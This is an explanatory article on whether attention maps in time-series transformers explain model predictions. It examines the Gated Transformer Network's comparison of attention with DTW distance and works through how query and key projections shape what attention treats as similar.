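# Attention maps in time-series transformers as explanations

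## What an attention map of a time series shows

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence by repeatedly mixing information between its elements. For each pair of elements, it computes an attention weight, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of one element enters the updated description of the other. An attention map is the grid of these weights, usually drawn as a heat map with large weights bright. Engineers first built transformers for machine translation, where the elements are words or pieces of words, and have since applied them to time series such as electricity demand, road traffic and heart recordings. Researchers working with time series often plot the map and read it as an explanation of what the model detected in the data.

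A time series is a sequence of measurements ordered in time. A multivariate time series has several parallel sequences, called channels. The quantity to predict is the target. In *A Transformer-based Framework for Multivariate Time Series Representation Learning*, Zerveas, Jayaraman and colleagues (2020) give the example of estimating a house's energy consumption for the day from temperature and humidity readings in nine rooms, together with weather data. The target can be a single number, as in this example, a class label such as a diagnosis, or the future values of the series themselves.

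### Time steps, patches and whole channels

A time series is not already divided into units the way a sentence is divided into words, so the model's designer has to choose what counts as a token. Because the model computes attention between tokens, this choice determines what a row of the map can mean.

In the model of Zerveas and colleagues, each token represents one time step. A linear layer turns the readings of all channels at that moment into a longer vector. A series of T steps gives a map with T rows and T columns, and the row for 10 a.m. shows which other moments the model draws on when it updates its description of 10 a.m. Because every token contains all the channels, the map cannot show which channel made a moment stand out. Single steps also carry little content. Zerveas and colleagues warn that with only one channel, attention would match all time steps with similar values, such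 as 18 degrees on a warming morning and 18 degrees on a cooling evening. In that case, they suggest comparing short windows instead of single values.

*A Time Series is Worth 64 Words* (Nie, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) introduces PatchTST, a forecasting model that uses windows of time steps as tokens. It cuts each channel into patches of 16 consecutive steps and starts a new patch every 8 steps, so a history of 336 steps becomes 42 tokens and the map shrinks from 336 × 336 cells to 42 × 42. Each row shows which stretches of the series the model uses when it updates one stretch. Neighbouring patches share half their readings, so the map reflects some resemblance between them even before training. PatchTST also processes each channel separately. For a road-traffic dataset with 862 channels, it produces 862 sets of maps, and no cell links two channels.

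A model can instead turn each channel's whole history into one token. *EMAformer* (2025) contrasts this design, which the forecasting model iTransformer introduced, with the older practice of combining all channels at one time step into a token. The map then has one row per channel, and each row shows which other channels the model draws on when it updates that channel. A bright cell between two channels does not show when one mattered to the other.

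PatchTST and iTransformer rescale each channel to mean zero and unit standard deviation before forming tokens. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) points out that an iTransformer token therefore lacks the mean and standard deviation of its own series. If a channel at a dangerous level and one at a harmless level have curves of the same shape, they produce the same token, and the attention map does not show the difference between them.

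### From tokens to weights

The computation comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. The model multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. To score token j for token i, it takes the dot product of i's query with j's key, that is, it multiplies the two vectors component by component and adds up the results. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole step reads

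Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where d is the length of a query or key vector. The division by √d keeps the scores in a workable range, since dot products of longer vectors tend to be larger. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum over the row. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These weights are the attention map, and the last multiplication uses them to form, for each token, a weighted average of all the value vectors.

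Some properties of an attention map follow from the formula alone. The weights in each row add up to 1, even when nothing in the series is useful. In a map of 42 patches, equal weights would each be 0.024, and a colour scale fitted to the largest value can make a weight of 0.05 look striking. The map is also not symmetric, because the query and key matrices differ, so channel A may attend heavily to channel B even if B barely attends to A.

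A head is one such computation with its own set of matrices. Vaswani and colleagues run eight heads in parallel and combine their outputs. Each layer consists of these heads and a feed-forward network, and the encoder, the part of the model that reads the input, has six layers. One input therefore yields 48 encoder maps, and a published figure typically shows one of them or an average. From the second layer on, each token is already a mixture of information from different positions, so a bright cell in the column for 10 a.m. refers to the vector at that position, and much of that vector's content may have come from other times that day.

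The map also leaves out two other parts of each layer, the residual connection and the feed-forward network. The residual connection adds a token's previous vector to the output of the attention step, so the token keeps its own content whatever the weights in its row, and the map's diagonal does not measure how much it keeps. The feed-forward network then transforms each token separately, through two linear steps with a simple non-linear function between them. How much of the model's processing the map misses depends on what each token represents. In iTransformer, only attention reads other channels, and *Quantum Neural Network Architectures for Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2025) describes the feed-forward networks as working across time. A layer can therefore process how a single channel changes over time, for example by picking out a trend or a sudden drop, without changing that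 layer's map.

### Three claims behind a bright cell

A reader who sees a bright cell between two inputs may conclude that the inputs look alike, that they share a factor relevant to the target, or that the model uses one when it processes the other. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

Resemblance is a claim about the raw data, and it needs a stated measure:

- Euclidean distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between two series, compared step by step.
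- Dynamic time warping (DTW) is the smallest total difference between two series when one may stretch or shrink in time to match the other.
- Pearson correlation is the covariance of two series divided by the product of their standard deviations, and runs from −1 to 1.

The measures can give different results. Two identical heartbeats a few steps apart are distant under Euclidean distance but close under DTW. For this reason, the survey *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes DTW as the more accurate measure of closeness between series. Correlation ignores level and scale. It ranks pairs exactly as Euclidean distance does once both series have mean zero and unit standard deviation.

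A relevant factor is a variable, known or hidden, that shapes the series and helps determine the target. The claim that two inputs share such a factor is about how the data were generated, and no measure of similarity can settle it. The direct way to test whether the model uses an input is to change that input, or block its path through the network, and observe the output.

Two inputs can be alike without sharing the factor that matters for the prediction. Suppose a model predicts pump breakdowns from two temperature sensors, one on the pump's casing and one on the wall of the pump house. Both readings rise by day and fall at night, so their correlation is close to 1. A worn bearing adds a degree or two to the casing temperature but doesn't affect the wall. If the cell between the two sensors is bright, the inputs do look alike, but what they share is the daily cycle, which is unrelated to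 breakdowns. The factor that matters is wear, which affects only the casing reading.

It is unclear whether the model uses the wall sensor. It may subtract the wall temperature from the casing temperature to isolate the heat of the bearing, in which case the wall sensor is useful because it does not register the fault. Or the large weight may multiply a value vector close to zero, so replacing the wall readings with noise would not change the prediction. In that case the bright cell would be a spurious pattern, reflecting neither a shared relevant factor nor an influence on the prediction. A vibration sensor on the bearing is the reverse case. Its trace has no daily cycle and looks nothing like the casing temperature, yet the two share the one relevant factor.

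### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning behind the model's prediction. An attention map is plausible to the degree that its bright cells match what people expect or what experts have marked, and faithful to the degree that those cells pick out what actually changes the output. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending alongside a convincing but unfaithful explanation and mistakes that explanation for the model's actual grounds.

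They conclude that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, since people who could tell whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning would not need the explanation. Human-provided labels have the same defect, because they record what the model ought to have done. A cardiologist who confirms that the bright stretch of a recording covers an abnormal beat has judged only whether the map is plausible. The map may highlight a relevant factor, but the classifier may still have based its decision on something else.

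Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heat-map as a claim about which inputs matter most, and note that tests of such claims commonly assume that each part of the input contributes independently of the rest. The pump-house example violates that assumption if the model uses the difference between the two temperatures, since neither reading means much without the other. Because an explanation simplifies the model and will fail on some inputs, they ask for degrees of faithfulness, perhaps for one task or one region of the data at a time, rather than dismissing heat-maps as worthless. Nobody has yet settled how to measure those degrees. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers still rely on indirect tests with differing assumptions, and the results can vary across tasks and models.

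### How maps came to serve as explanations

The idea that attention can help explain a model dates back to the original transformer paper, where Vaswani and colleagues mention as a side benefit that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models". They report that many heads behave in ways related to the grammar and meaning of the sentence, which a reader can check against the sentence itself. Time series offer less to check against, and Zhao and colleagues think judging by eye is of limited use for them because people find such data hard to grasp intuitively.

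In *Focusing on What is Relevant*, Vinayavekhin, Chaudhury and colleagues (2018) introduced an attention layer for time series that they describe as interpretable by construction. One of their tasks was to fill a 60-frame gap in 160-frame recordings of human movement. To rebuild frame 75, inside the gap, the layer drew on frames 35, 111 and 114, in which the body has a similar pose. They call this more plausible than the result of an earlier attention method, which also drew on dissimilar poses. Their evidence for the map is therefore that the poses look alike, but a dissimilar pose could also help to rebuild a movement, and their table of errors for this task omits the earlier method. Their map still has a stronger case as an explanation than a transformer's would, because their network encodes each frame separately and passes only the weighted sum to the decoder, with no residual connection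 around the attention layer and no further attention layers on top.

By 2023, reading attention weights as measures of importance was standard enough that Zhao and colleagues classed attention under "inherently interpretable models". They state the key assumption that the weights correspond to the relative importance of the input segments. They also report that this is disputed, and claim only that attention weights can somewhat reflect a model's behaviour under certain circumstances. In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg had used attention as their example of why claims of inherent interpretability need verification.

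*TimeMIL* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) builds that assumption into its method. Its classifier adds a class token to the series, an extra learned vector whose final state is the only input to the step that computes the label. The paper takes the class token's row of the attention map as the importance of each time point, and calls the method "naturally interpretable" on that basis. Reading this row makes sense, since everything that decides the label passes through the class token. But a convolutional network blends neighbouring time points before attention begins, and the second of the two transformer blocks works on tokens that the first has already mixed. The evidence in the main text is a figure of example maps, from one synthetic and two public datasets, in which the bright points fall on the patterns of interest. The model's average accuracy over 26 datasets is 77.4%, higher than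 that of the ten methods it is compared with, but a model can classify well without its attention map being faithful.

Among these papers, only the one on the Gated Transformer Network, a classifier from 2021, bases its case for the map as an explanation on a stated measure of similarity between the inputs. It compares its maps with distances between the series.

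## How the Gated Transformer Network's attention compared with distance

In *Gated Transformer Networks for Multivariate Time Series Classification*, Liu, Ren and colleagues (2021) designed the Gated Transformer Network (GTN) to process relations between moments separately from relations between channels, so it produces two kinds of attention map. They compared one map of each kind with a matrix of distances computed from the raw data.

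### Two towers and a gate

GTN contains two transformer encoders, which Liu and colleagues call towers. The step-wise tower computes attention between time steps, and the channel-wise tower computes it between whole channels. Both towers receive the same table of numbers, with rows and columns swapped for the channel-wise tower.

Each tower first passes its tokens through a linear layer and the tanh function, which maps every number to between −1 and 1. The step-wise tower then adds a positional encoding, numbers that mark each step's place in the series, so steps with identical readings still have different tokens. The channel-wise tower has no such encoding because the order of channels in a file carries no meaning. Two channels with identical readings therefore enter the tower as identical tokens.

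A gate combines the results. If C is the output of the channel-wise tower and S the output of the step-wise tower, the gate computes

h = W · Concat(C, S) + b

g₁, g₂ = softmax(h)

y = Concat(g₁C, g₂S)

A linear layer reduces the joined outputs of the two towers to two numbers. Softmax turns these into weights that add up to 1, and each weight scales the output of one tower. The model classifies the series from the scaled outputs, y. Because it computes the gate weights separately for each series, it can rely mostly on moments for one and mostly on channels for another.

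Liu and colleagues tested GTN on 13 public datasets. They found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between GTN and two convolutional networks, FCN and ResNet, which use no attention.

### The vowel recordings

The attention maps come from the JapaneseVowels dataset. Kudo, Toyama and Shimbo (2000), in *Japanese vowels*, describe it as 640 recordings of nine men saying the vowels /a/ and /e/ one after the other. The task is to identify the speaker, with 270 recordings for training and 370 for testing. Researchers still use the data as a benchmark, and *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning* (2026) includes it in an archive for testing classifiers.

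Each channel tracks one of 12 numbers, called cepstrum coefficients, through a recording, rather than the output of a separate sensor. Speech analysis cuts the recording into short frames and computes the 12 coefficients for each frame to describe how its energy is spread over low and high frequencies. According to UCI's *Japanese Vowels* page, frames last 25.6 milliseconds and start 6.4 milliseconds apart, so neighbouring frames share three quarters of their sound. A recording has between 7 and 29 frames, so the longest lasts about a fifth of a second.

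The coefficients differ in level and range. Kudo, Toyama and Shimbo's *JapaneseVowels* entry in OpenML, a public repository, lists rounded statistics for each one. The first coefficient averages about 1 and the second about −0.5, while the averages of the other ten all round to 0. Over the whole dataset, the first two each span roughly three units, and the last two stay between −0.5 and 0.5.

Identifying the speaker is fairly easy. Kudo and colleagues reported 94.1% accuracy for their own classifier and 96.2% for a hidden Markov model, an older statistical method for sequences. GTN reached 98.7%, slightly below FCN at 99.3% and ResNet at 99.2%. When Liu and colleagues trained the towers separately, the channel-wise tower reached 98.3% and the step-wise tower 96.0%. The full model classified one or two more of the 370 test recordings correctly than the channel-wise tower did.

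### Four pairs of channels

Liu and colleagues chose one recording and drew its channel-wise attention map next to a matrix of the DTW distances between channels. They then labelled four blocks of the attention map and plotted the corresponding channels to compare their shapes by eye.

Channels 6 and 7 both had relatively high attention scores with channel 11, and their curves had a similar shape and trend to channel 11's. Channels 3 and 4 had a very high score and followed a very similar trend. Channels 3 and 11 had one of the lowest scores, and their trends were different or even opposite. In all four pairs, the attention score matched how similar the curves looked.

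The DTW distance between channels 3 and 11 did not match the attention between them. It was very small, although one curve roughly reverses the other. Liu and colleagues concluded that a small DTW distance does not mean two sequences are similar.

The GTN paper compares the result with language models, where it takes attention to indicate how closely words are related in meaning. It suggests that similar channels in GTN are active together and push the model towards the final label. The plotted curves support only the claim about similarity.

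### Time steps

Liu and colleagues used Euclidean distance for the step-wise map. Comparing frame 5 with frame 9 means comparing two sets of 12 readings, and neither set extends over time, so DTW would have no time axis to warp. Shifaz, Pelletier and colleagues (2021) note in *Elastic Similarity and Distance Measures for Multivariate Time Series* that DTW without warping is equivalent to Euclidean distance, so the two matrices use related measures.

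The link was weaker here. Liu and colleagues thought that distance and shape had some influence on the attention scores, but called the effect "not that obvious" and left it for future work. The tower's design may partly explain why. Its positional encoding lets a score depend on when a frame occurs, which Euclidean distance ignores. The distance also depends mainly on the coefficients that vary most, such as the first two, whereas the tower can learn to give more weight to a coefficient with a small range.

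The mask may also matter. Liu and colleagues describe a mask that prevents a step from attending to later steps and to padding, the filler that brings short recordings up to full length. If the plotted model used it, every weight from an earlier frame to a later one was zero, however close the two frames were. Padded frames would also receive no attention, even though they are identical to each other. A distance matrix has neither restriction, so a fair comparison would leave out those cells.

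### How DTW can rate opposite trends as close

A small example shows how DTW can give the result for channels 3 and 11. Take three series:

a = (0, 1, 2, 3)

b = (10, 11, 12, 13)

c = (3, 2, 1, 0)

Series b has the same shape as a, ten units higher. Series c is a in reverse.

DTW fills in a table with one row for each step of the first series and one column for each step of the second. Every cell adds the difference between the two readings to the smallest total in the neighbouring cells already filled in:

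D(i, j) = |xᵢ − yⱼ| + min{D(i−1, j−1), D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1)}

The bottom right cell is the distance. For a and c, the totals are:

| | c₁ = 3 | c₂ = 2 | c₃ = 1 | c₄ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ = 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| a₂ = 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| a₃ = 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| a₄ = 3 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 8 |

The DTW distance between a and its mirror image is 8. Matching the steps in order gives differences of 3, 1, 1 and 3, and no stretching in time makes the total smaller. Series a and b differ by 10 at each of the four steps, so matching them in order gives a total of 40. Stretching would reduce some of these differences to 9 or less, but it would add more matches to the total. DTW therefore puts a five times closer to its mirror image than to b, which has the same shape as a.

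Shifaz and colleagues define DTW with squared differences, which widens the gap. *An Empirical Evaluation of Similarity Measures for Time Series Classification* (2014) points out that users can also choose other costs or adjust the total for the length of the alignment. Liu and colleagues do not state which version they computed. The disagreement with correlation does not depend on whether the cost is absolute or squared:

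| Pair | DTW, absolute cost | DTW, squared cost | DTW after centring, absolute cost | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b (same shape, different level) | 40 | 400 | 0 | +1 |
| a and c (opposite shape, same level) | 8 | 20 | 8 | −1 |

Centring subtracts each series' own mean, which turns a and b into the same series, (−1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5), and reduces their distance to 0. The distance between a and c stays at 8 because they already had the same mean. After centring, DTW and correlation rank the two pairs in the same order.

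The range of the series also affects their DTW distance. If a and c shrink to a tenth of their size, so that one rises from 0 to 0.3 and the other falls from 0.3 to 0, the distance drops to 0.8, although they are still exact opposites. Centring does not correct this, but dividing each centred series by its standard deviation raises the distance to about 7.2, whatever the original size. The two steps together are called z-normalisation.

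Another remedy is differencing, which replaces each reading with its change from the previous one. *ABBA* (2020), a paper on compressing time series into symbols, recommends it when DTW is a poor measure of shape. Differencing turns a and b into (1, 1, 1) and c into (−1, −1, −1), so the DTW distance is 0 between a and b and 6 between a and c.

### What normalisation could change for the vowels

Liu and colleagues state that they did not preprocess the data. Their DTW matrix therefore probably reflects the channels' level and range as well as their shape, and level and range could explain the small distance between channels 3 and 11. Whether their numbering starts at 0 or 1, channel 11 is one of the two coefficients that stay between −0.5 and 0.5, and channel 3 is one whose average rounds to 0. Two curves that stay near 0 have a small DTW distance even when one rises while the other falls.

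The first coefficient has the opposite problem. Its average is about 1, unlike all the others, so DTW would put it far from a channel with exactly the same shape but an average near 0. If the heat map's colours cover the full range of distances, a few such large distances could also make the remaining pairs look alike.

The mismatch between attention and DTW may thus come largely from leaving the data unscaled. With normalised channels, DTW might well have put channels 3 and 11 far apart, in agreement with the attention map. Liu and colleagues do not report that comparison. The issue is easy to overlook because DTW is often applied to data that is already normalised. *Deep learning for time series classification* (2018), a review whose evaluation procedure Liu and colleagues partly follow, notes that the series in the standard archive of single-channel datasets are z-normalised.

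In *The UEA multivariate time series classification archive, 2018*, Bagnall, Dau and colleagues (2018) classified each test recording by finding the most similar training recording. With a version of DTW that aligns each channel separately, they reached 95.9% accuracy on JapaneseVowels, with or without normalisation. On another dataset, Handwriting, normalisation cut the accuracy of the same method from 50.9% to 31.6%. The method compares each channel with the same channel in another recording, and in JapaneseVowels those already have similar levels. Liu and colleagues compared different channels within one recording, where the levels differ much more, so the unchanged accuracy on JapaneseVowels does not show that normalisation would leave their matrix unchanged.

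### Similar shape and shared cause

Liu and colleagues sum up the channel-wise comparison by writing that attention "tends to grab the similar sequences where DTW shows no clear differentiated factors". In context, this means that attention can separate shapes when DTW does not. The preceding sentences are about channels 3 and 11, which DTW rates as close and attention keeps apart, so the "factors" are differences in the DTW matrix. Out of context, the sentence could be misread as saying that attention joins channels that merely look alike and have no relevant factor in common.

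The experiment could not have tested the stronger reading. All 12 channels describe the same man saying the same two vowels, and the analysis computes them from the same frames of sound, so every pair shares the relevant factor, the speaker's voice, as a common cause. Testing whether attention links similar channels that share no relevant factor would require channels that resemble each other but are known to have different causes, such as the two thermometers in the pump-house example.

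Channels 3, 4 and 11 all come from the same voice, but channels 3 and 4 received a high score while channels 3 and 11 received a low one. This suggests that attention does not simply mark a shared relevant factor. However, some coefficients may carry much more information about the speaker than others, and Liu and colleagues did not measure how much each one carries.

### One recording and a chosen set of blocks

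Liu and colleagues discuss four of the 66 pairs that the twelve channels form, all from one recording. They do not state which head or layer the map comes from, or whether a network trained from a different random starting point would produce a similar one. DTW gives each pair one distance, but the attention map has two weights for each pair, one in each direction. Liu and colleagues label only one block per pair.

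They also don't estimate how often the same agreement would arise by chance. Each recording passes from one vowel to another, so a rough estimate can assume that every coefficient either mainly rises or mainly falls, independently and with equal probability. Two channels would then move in the same direction half the time, and all four pairs would have a 1 in 16 chance of fitting the reported pattern even if attention had nothing to do with shape. The agreement would be weak evidence if someone had picked the pairs in advance, and it is weaker here because Liu and colleagues chose which blocks to label.

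A more convincing comparison would rank all 66 pairs of channels by attention and by normalised distance, measure how well the two rankings agree over all 370 test recordings, and repeat the calculation with the channels shuffled. All the data are public.

Even if the rankings agreed perfectly, that would not show whether the model uses the channels it attends to. Liu and colleagues did not alter a channel or block an attention weight to see whether the predicted speaker changed. Kalnāre and colleagues later used activation patching to intervene inside a transformer trained on the same vowel data.

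### When the gate turns a tower down

In GTN, a map can also belong to a tower that contributes little to the prediction. Liu and colleagues examined the gate weights on AUSLAN, a dataset of Australian sign language with 22 channels and 95 classes. For one recording, the step-wise tower received a weight of 0.9899 and the channel-wise tower 0.0101. The channel-wise map might show a clear pattern of similar channels, but the gate multiplied that tower's output by about 0.01 before classification. The final layer could partly offset this with large weights, so the gate weight is not an exact measure of influence. Such a low weight is still a good reason not to explain that prediction by the channel-wise map.

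The balance between the towers varies by recording. For a second recording, the paper gives weights of 0.0443 and 0.5557, which cannot both be correct because they must add up to 1. Whichever is right, the channel-wise tower had the larger share. On average, the step-wise tower received 0.7786 and the channel-wise tower 0.2214. This fits the results on AUSLAN when the towers were trained separately, where the step-wise tower reached 97.0% accuracy and the channel-wise tower 94.5%.

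Liu and colleagues do not give the gate weights for the vowel recording whose maps they plotted. The channel-wise tower alone reached 98.3% accuracy on the vowels, so the full model plausibly relies on that tower. But a tower trained alone has to solve the whole task, so it may learn different attention from one trained together with the other tower. The gate weights for the plotted recording, which the model already computes, would be more direct evidence.

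### Related comparisons since 2021

No published study appears to have repeated the comparison between GTN's attention and distance on more recordings. The closest later work is *Attention Mechanism in Randomized Time Warping* (Hiraoka, Okamura and colleagues, 2025), which compares self-attention with randomized time warping, a generalisation of DTW that weights each element of a sequence to produce features that separate the classes. In motion recognition, these weights had an average correlation of 0.80 with self-attention weights.

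The high correlation between randomized time warping and the transformer's attention is a stronger numerical result than any in the GTN paper, but it does not show that attention follows resemblance in the raw data. Ordinary DTW computes a distance from the raw readings without using class labels, whereas randomized time warping searches for weights that help tell the classes apart. A transformer trained to classify learns its attention for the same purpose.

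Other examples do not fit the idea that attention picks out similar channels. *PSformer* (2024) presents a forecasting transformer whose attention can link a moment in one channel with a moment in another. In one of its example maps, two channels attend strongly to each other when both change sharply in opposite directions. GTN, by contrast, gave a pair of channels with opposite trends one of its lowest scores. The models and tasks differ, so both observations can be correct. But strong attention can seem reasonable whether channels move together or in opposite directions, which leaves a reader much freedom when judging a few plots by eye.

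## Why attention weights measure a learned similarity

The attention formula can give a high weight to two channels that move together or to two that move in opposite directions. The score behind each weight measures a kind of closeness between the query and the key, which are learned projections of the tokens, rather than between the tokens themselves. The score also depends on the magnitude of the key vector.

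### Distance and key length

Write ‖q‖ for the length of a vector q, the square root of the sum of its squared components. The squared distance between a query q and a key k is

‖q − k‖² = ‖q‖² + ‖k‖² − 2 q·k

and solving for the dot product gives

q·k = (‖q‖² + ‖k‖² − ‖q − k‖²) / 2

The model divides this score by √d and the softmax raises e to the result. The exponential of a sum is a product, so

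exp(q·k / √d) = exp(‖q‖² / (2√d)) · exp(‖k‖² / (2√d)) · exp(−‖q − k‖² / (2√d))

The factor containing ‖q‖² is the same for every key in a row, so it cancels when the softmax divides by the row's sum. This leaves

weight ∝ exp(−‖q − k‖² / (2√d)) · exp(‖k‖² / (2√d))

The left factor is a Gaussian kernel, a bell-shaped function that equals 1 when query and key coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The right factor depends only on the key and grows with its length. If two keys are equally far from a query, the longer one gets the larger weight. In a head with d = 8, its weight is ten times larger if the keys' squared lengths differ by 13.

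Because of this factor, a token may attend more to another token than to itself. Suppose the query and key matrices leave tokens unchanged. The token (1, 0) then scores 1 with itself and 5 with the token (5, 0). If these are the only two tokens in the row and d = 2, the weights are 0.06 and 0.94. In a time series, the longer vector could be a spike, or a channel with unusually large swings. The same factor applies in every row, so a long key tends to brighten its whole column, which may cause some of the vertical stripes in published maps. A long key has this advantage only if it points at least partly in the query's direction. The token (−5, 0) is as long as (5, 0) but scores −5, because its distance from the query outweighs its length.

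Normalisation layers reduce differences in length between token vectors. The key matrix can bring these differences back by stretching some directions more than others.

The query's length also matters, although its own factor cancels. Doubling a query doubles every score in its row and makes the weights more uneven. A query of zero makes all scores zero and all weights equal. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) shows that near this point the output can change arbitrarily fast with the input if the other tokens are spread widely enough. A series rescaled to mean zero may have many stretches close to zero, so some rows of its map could be almost uniform unless positional encodings or bias terms lengthen the query.

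To remove the key-length factor, Kim and colleagues replaced the score with −‖q − k‖²/√d, which makes the weights depend only on the distance between query and key. The modified transformer performed very similarly to the original at predicting English text character by character. *Understanding Optimization of Deep Learning via Jacobian Matrix and Lipschitz Constant* (2023) reviews another variant, which rescales queries and keys to length 1 so that only the angle between them matters.

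### Attention as a kernel smoother

In statistics, a kernel is a function that scores how similar two inputs are. A kernel smoother uses those scores to form a weighted average. To estimate the temperature at noon from noisy readings, for example, it averages the readings around noon and gives the nearest ones the most weight. Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Transformer Dissection*, showed that attention has the same form:

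output for token i = Σⱼ κ(xᵢ, xⱼ) vⱼ / Σⱼ κ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are tokens, vⱼ is the value vector of token j, and κ is the exponential of the scaled dot product. The temperature smoother has a fixed kernel based on nearness in time, whereas a transformer learns its kernel from the training data.

Strictly defined, a kernel must be symmetric, meaning that κ(a, b) equals κ(b, a), and positive semi-definite. Tsai and colleagues relax both requirements because attention uses separate query and key matrices. *Transformers are Deep Infinite-Dimensional Non-Mercer Binary Kernel Machines* (2021) proves that dot-product attention can learn any asymmetric indefinite kernel. Such a kernel can score a pair differently in each direction and can give an input a low score with itself. Calling the score a "similarity" therefore barely restricts what a high score can mean.

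Tsai and colleagues also tested whether the choice of kernel matters. They replaced the exponential of the dot product with a Gaussian kernel in a German-to-English translation model and a text-prediction model. The translation score rose from 33.98 to 34.26 (higher is better), and the text model's perplexity rose from 24.10 to 24.13 (lower is better). Using the same matrix for queries and keys also made little difference, though Kim and colleagues found a small loss from that change. Language models can apparently work without the key-length factor, but a standard transformer still has it, so anyone reading its attention map has to account for it.

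Some forecasting models build in a different measure of similarity. *DRAformer* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2022) bases its attention weights partly on a Gaussian kernel with a learned width. The kernel's input is the time between two steps multiplied by a distance between the changes in the readings around them. A large weight means that the steps are close in time, the changes are alike, or both. On electricity data, replacing the whole attention design with standard multi-head attention raised the mean absolute error by 15.8% on average. The design also has a second component that compares distributions, so the experiment does not isolate the benefit of the distance.

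Kimura, Izumitani and Kashima (2025), in *XicorAttention*, interpret the ordinary dot product as a measure of linear correlation between query and key. If both vectors have mean zero, it equals their Pearson correlation multiplied by their lengths. This correlation is computed across the d learned features, not the time steps of the raw series, so two channels can have a raw correlation near 1 and a dot product near 0. *XicorAttention* replaces the dot product with a rank coefficient that also detects non-linear relationships, and reports forecasting improvements of up to about 9.1%. The coefficient is equally high whether the key's features rise or fall as the query's features rise, so a bright cell in this model does not distinguish projections that agree from those that are opposite.

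### How projections change what counts as similar

With the matrices written out, the score before scaling is

q·k = xᵢ W_Q W_Kᵀ xⱼᵀ

If the query and key matrices are equal, attention compares tokens after one shared transformation, which may stretch some features and ignore others. Identical tokens still have a distance of zero, but with separate matrices they may not, because a token's query can lie far from its key.

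In the simplest example, the key matrix is the query matrix with every sign reversed. A token's query then lies closest to the keys of tokens that are the token's mirror image, so a rising patch attends to falling ones. PSformer may have learned a projection like this and GTN a different one, which would explain why they treat opposite trends differently.

The query and key projections can also score a delayed copy of a pattern higher than an exact copy. Suppose each patch has four steps, the query matrix leaves patches unchanged, and the key matrix shifts them one step earlier. A patch with a pulse at its second step gives the query (0, 1, 0, 0). A patch with the pulse at its third step, (0, 0, 1, 0), becomes the key (0, 1, 0, 0) and scores 1, while an identical copy of the query's patch becomes (1, 0, 0, 0) and scores 0. The head therefore gives more weight to the delayed pulse than to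 the exact match, which is useful if one sensor is downstream of another.

The query and key matrices can extract different quantities from the tokens. If each token holds the temperature and humidity at one time step, the query matrix might keep only temperature and the key matrix only humidity. Hot time steps would then attend to humid ones, whether or not those were also hot.

Two nearly identical tokens have nearly identical columns in the attention map, because keys are linear functions of tokens and every query therefore gives both tokens nearly the same weight. Their rows are also nearly identical, because queries are linear functions of tokens too. But the weight the two tokens give each other can still be low, leaving the cell where they meet dark. Comparing whole rows and columns is therefore better than looking for bright cells when using a map to find which channels the model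 treats as interchangeable.

Position also affects the attention weights. In the original transformer, each token is the sum of a content vector f and a position vector t, so the score is the dot product of (fᵢ + tᵢ)W_Q with (fⱼ + tⱼ)W_K. Multiplying out gives four terms: content with content, content with position, position with content, and position with position. The last term does not depend on the readings. If it favours tokens one day apart, the map will show diagonal bands one day apart, even for a series with no daily cycle. Tsai and colleagues also computed separate kernels for content and position and multiplied them, which removes the two cross terms. This raised the translation score from 33.98 to 34.71. Plotting the two kernels of such a model separately would show how much of a pattern comes from position.

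### A worked example

Suppose each token has two features. The first is a nuisance, such as the daily temperature cycle in the pump-house example, and the second is the factor that determines the target, such as wear. The query token is (3, 1), and its attention row contains only two candidates. Token A, (3, −1), is the lookalike, with the same nuisance value but the opposite factor value. Token B, (0.5, 1), has the same factor value but a much smaller nuisance value.

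If the query and key matrices leave tokens unchanged, the scores are

q·A = 3 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 8

q·B = 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2.5

With d = 2, the difference after scaling is 5.5/√2, or about 3.9, and A gets a weight of about 0.98. If both matrices instead keep only the factor, the query becomes 1, A becomes −1 and B becomes 1. Since d is now 1, scaling leaves the scores at −1 and 1, and B gets a weight of about 0.88. The data are the same in both cases, but the bright cell has moved from A, the lookalike, to B, which shares the factor.

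| How the head scores the candidates | Weight on A (lookalike) | Weight on B (same factor) |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product, tokens unchanged | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Gaussian factor alone, without key length | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Score of Kim and colleagues, tokens unchanged | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Dot product, nuisance scaled to 0.52 of its size | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Dot product, factor only | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Dot product, factor only, sign of keys reversed | 0.88 | 0.12 |

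Most of A's lead in the first row comes from its length. A is closer to the query than B, with squared distances of 4 and 6.25, but distance alone would give A a weight of only 0.69. The key-length factor raises that weight to 0.98 because A's squared length is 10 and B's is 1.25. If the model compared only angles, A and B would score almost the same, with cosines of 0.80 and 0.71.

A is bright in the first row of the table because it shares the query's nuisance, and in the last row because it has the opposite factor. A heat map would look much the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires examining the projections or running an experiment that changes the nuisance and the factor separately.

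### Which similarity training produces

Training adjusts the projection matrices to reduce prediction error, whether or not a head identifies the cause of the target. If a nuisance variable is correlated with the target in the training data, attending to time steps with similar values of that variable lowers the error, so the projections retain it. For example, if most failures in a pump-breakdown dataset happened on hot afternoons, the projections would retain information about temperature and time of day.

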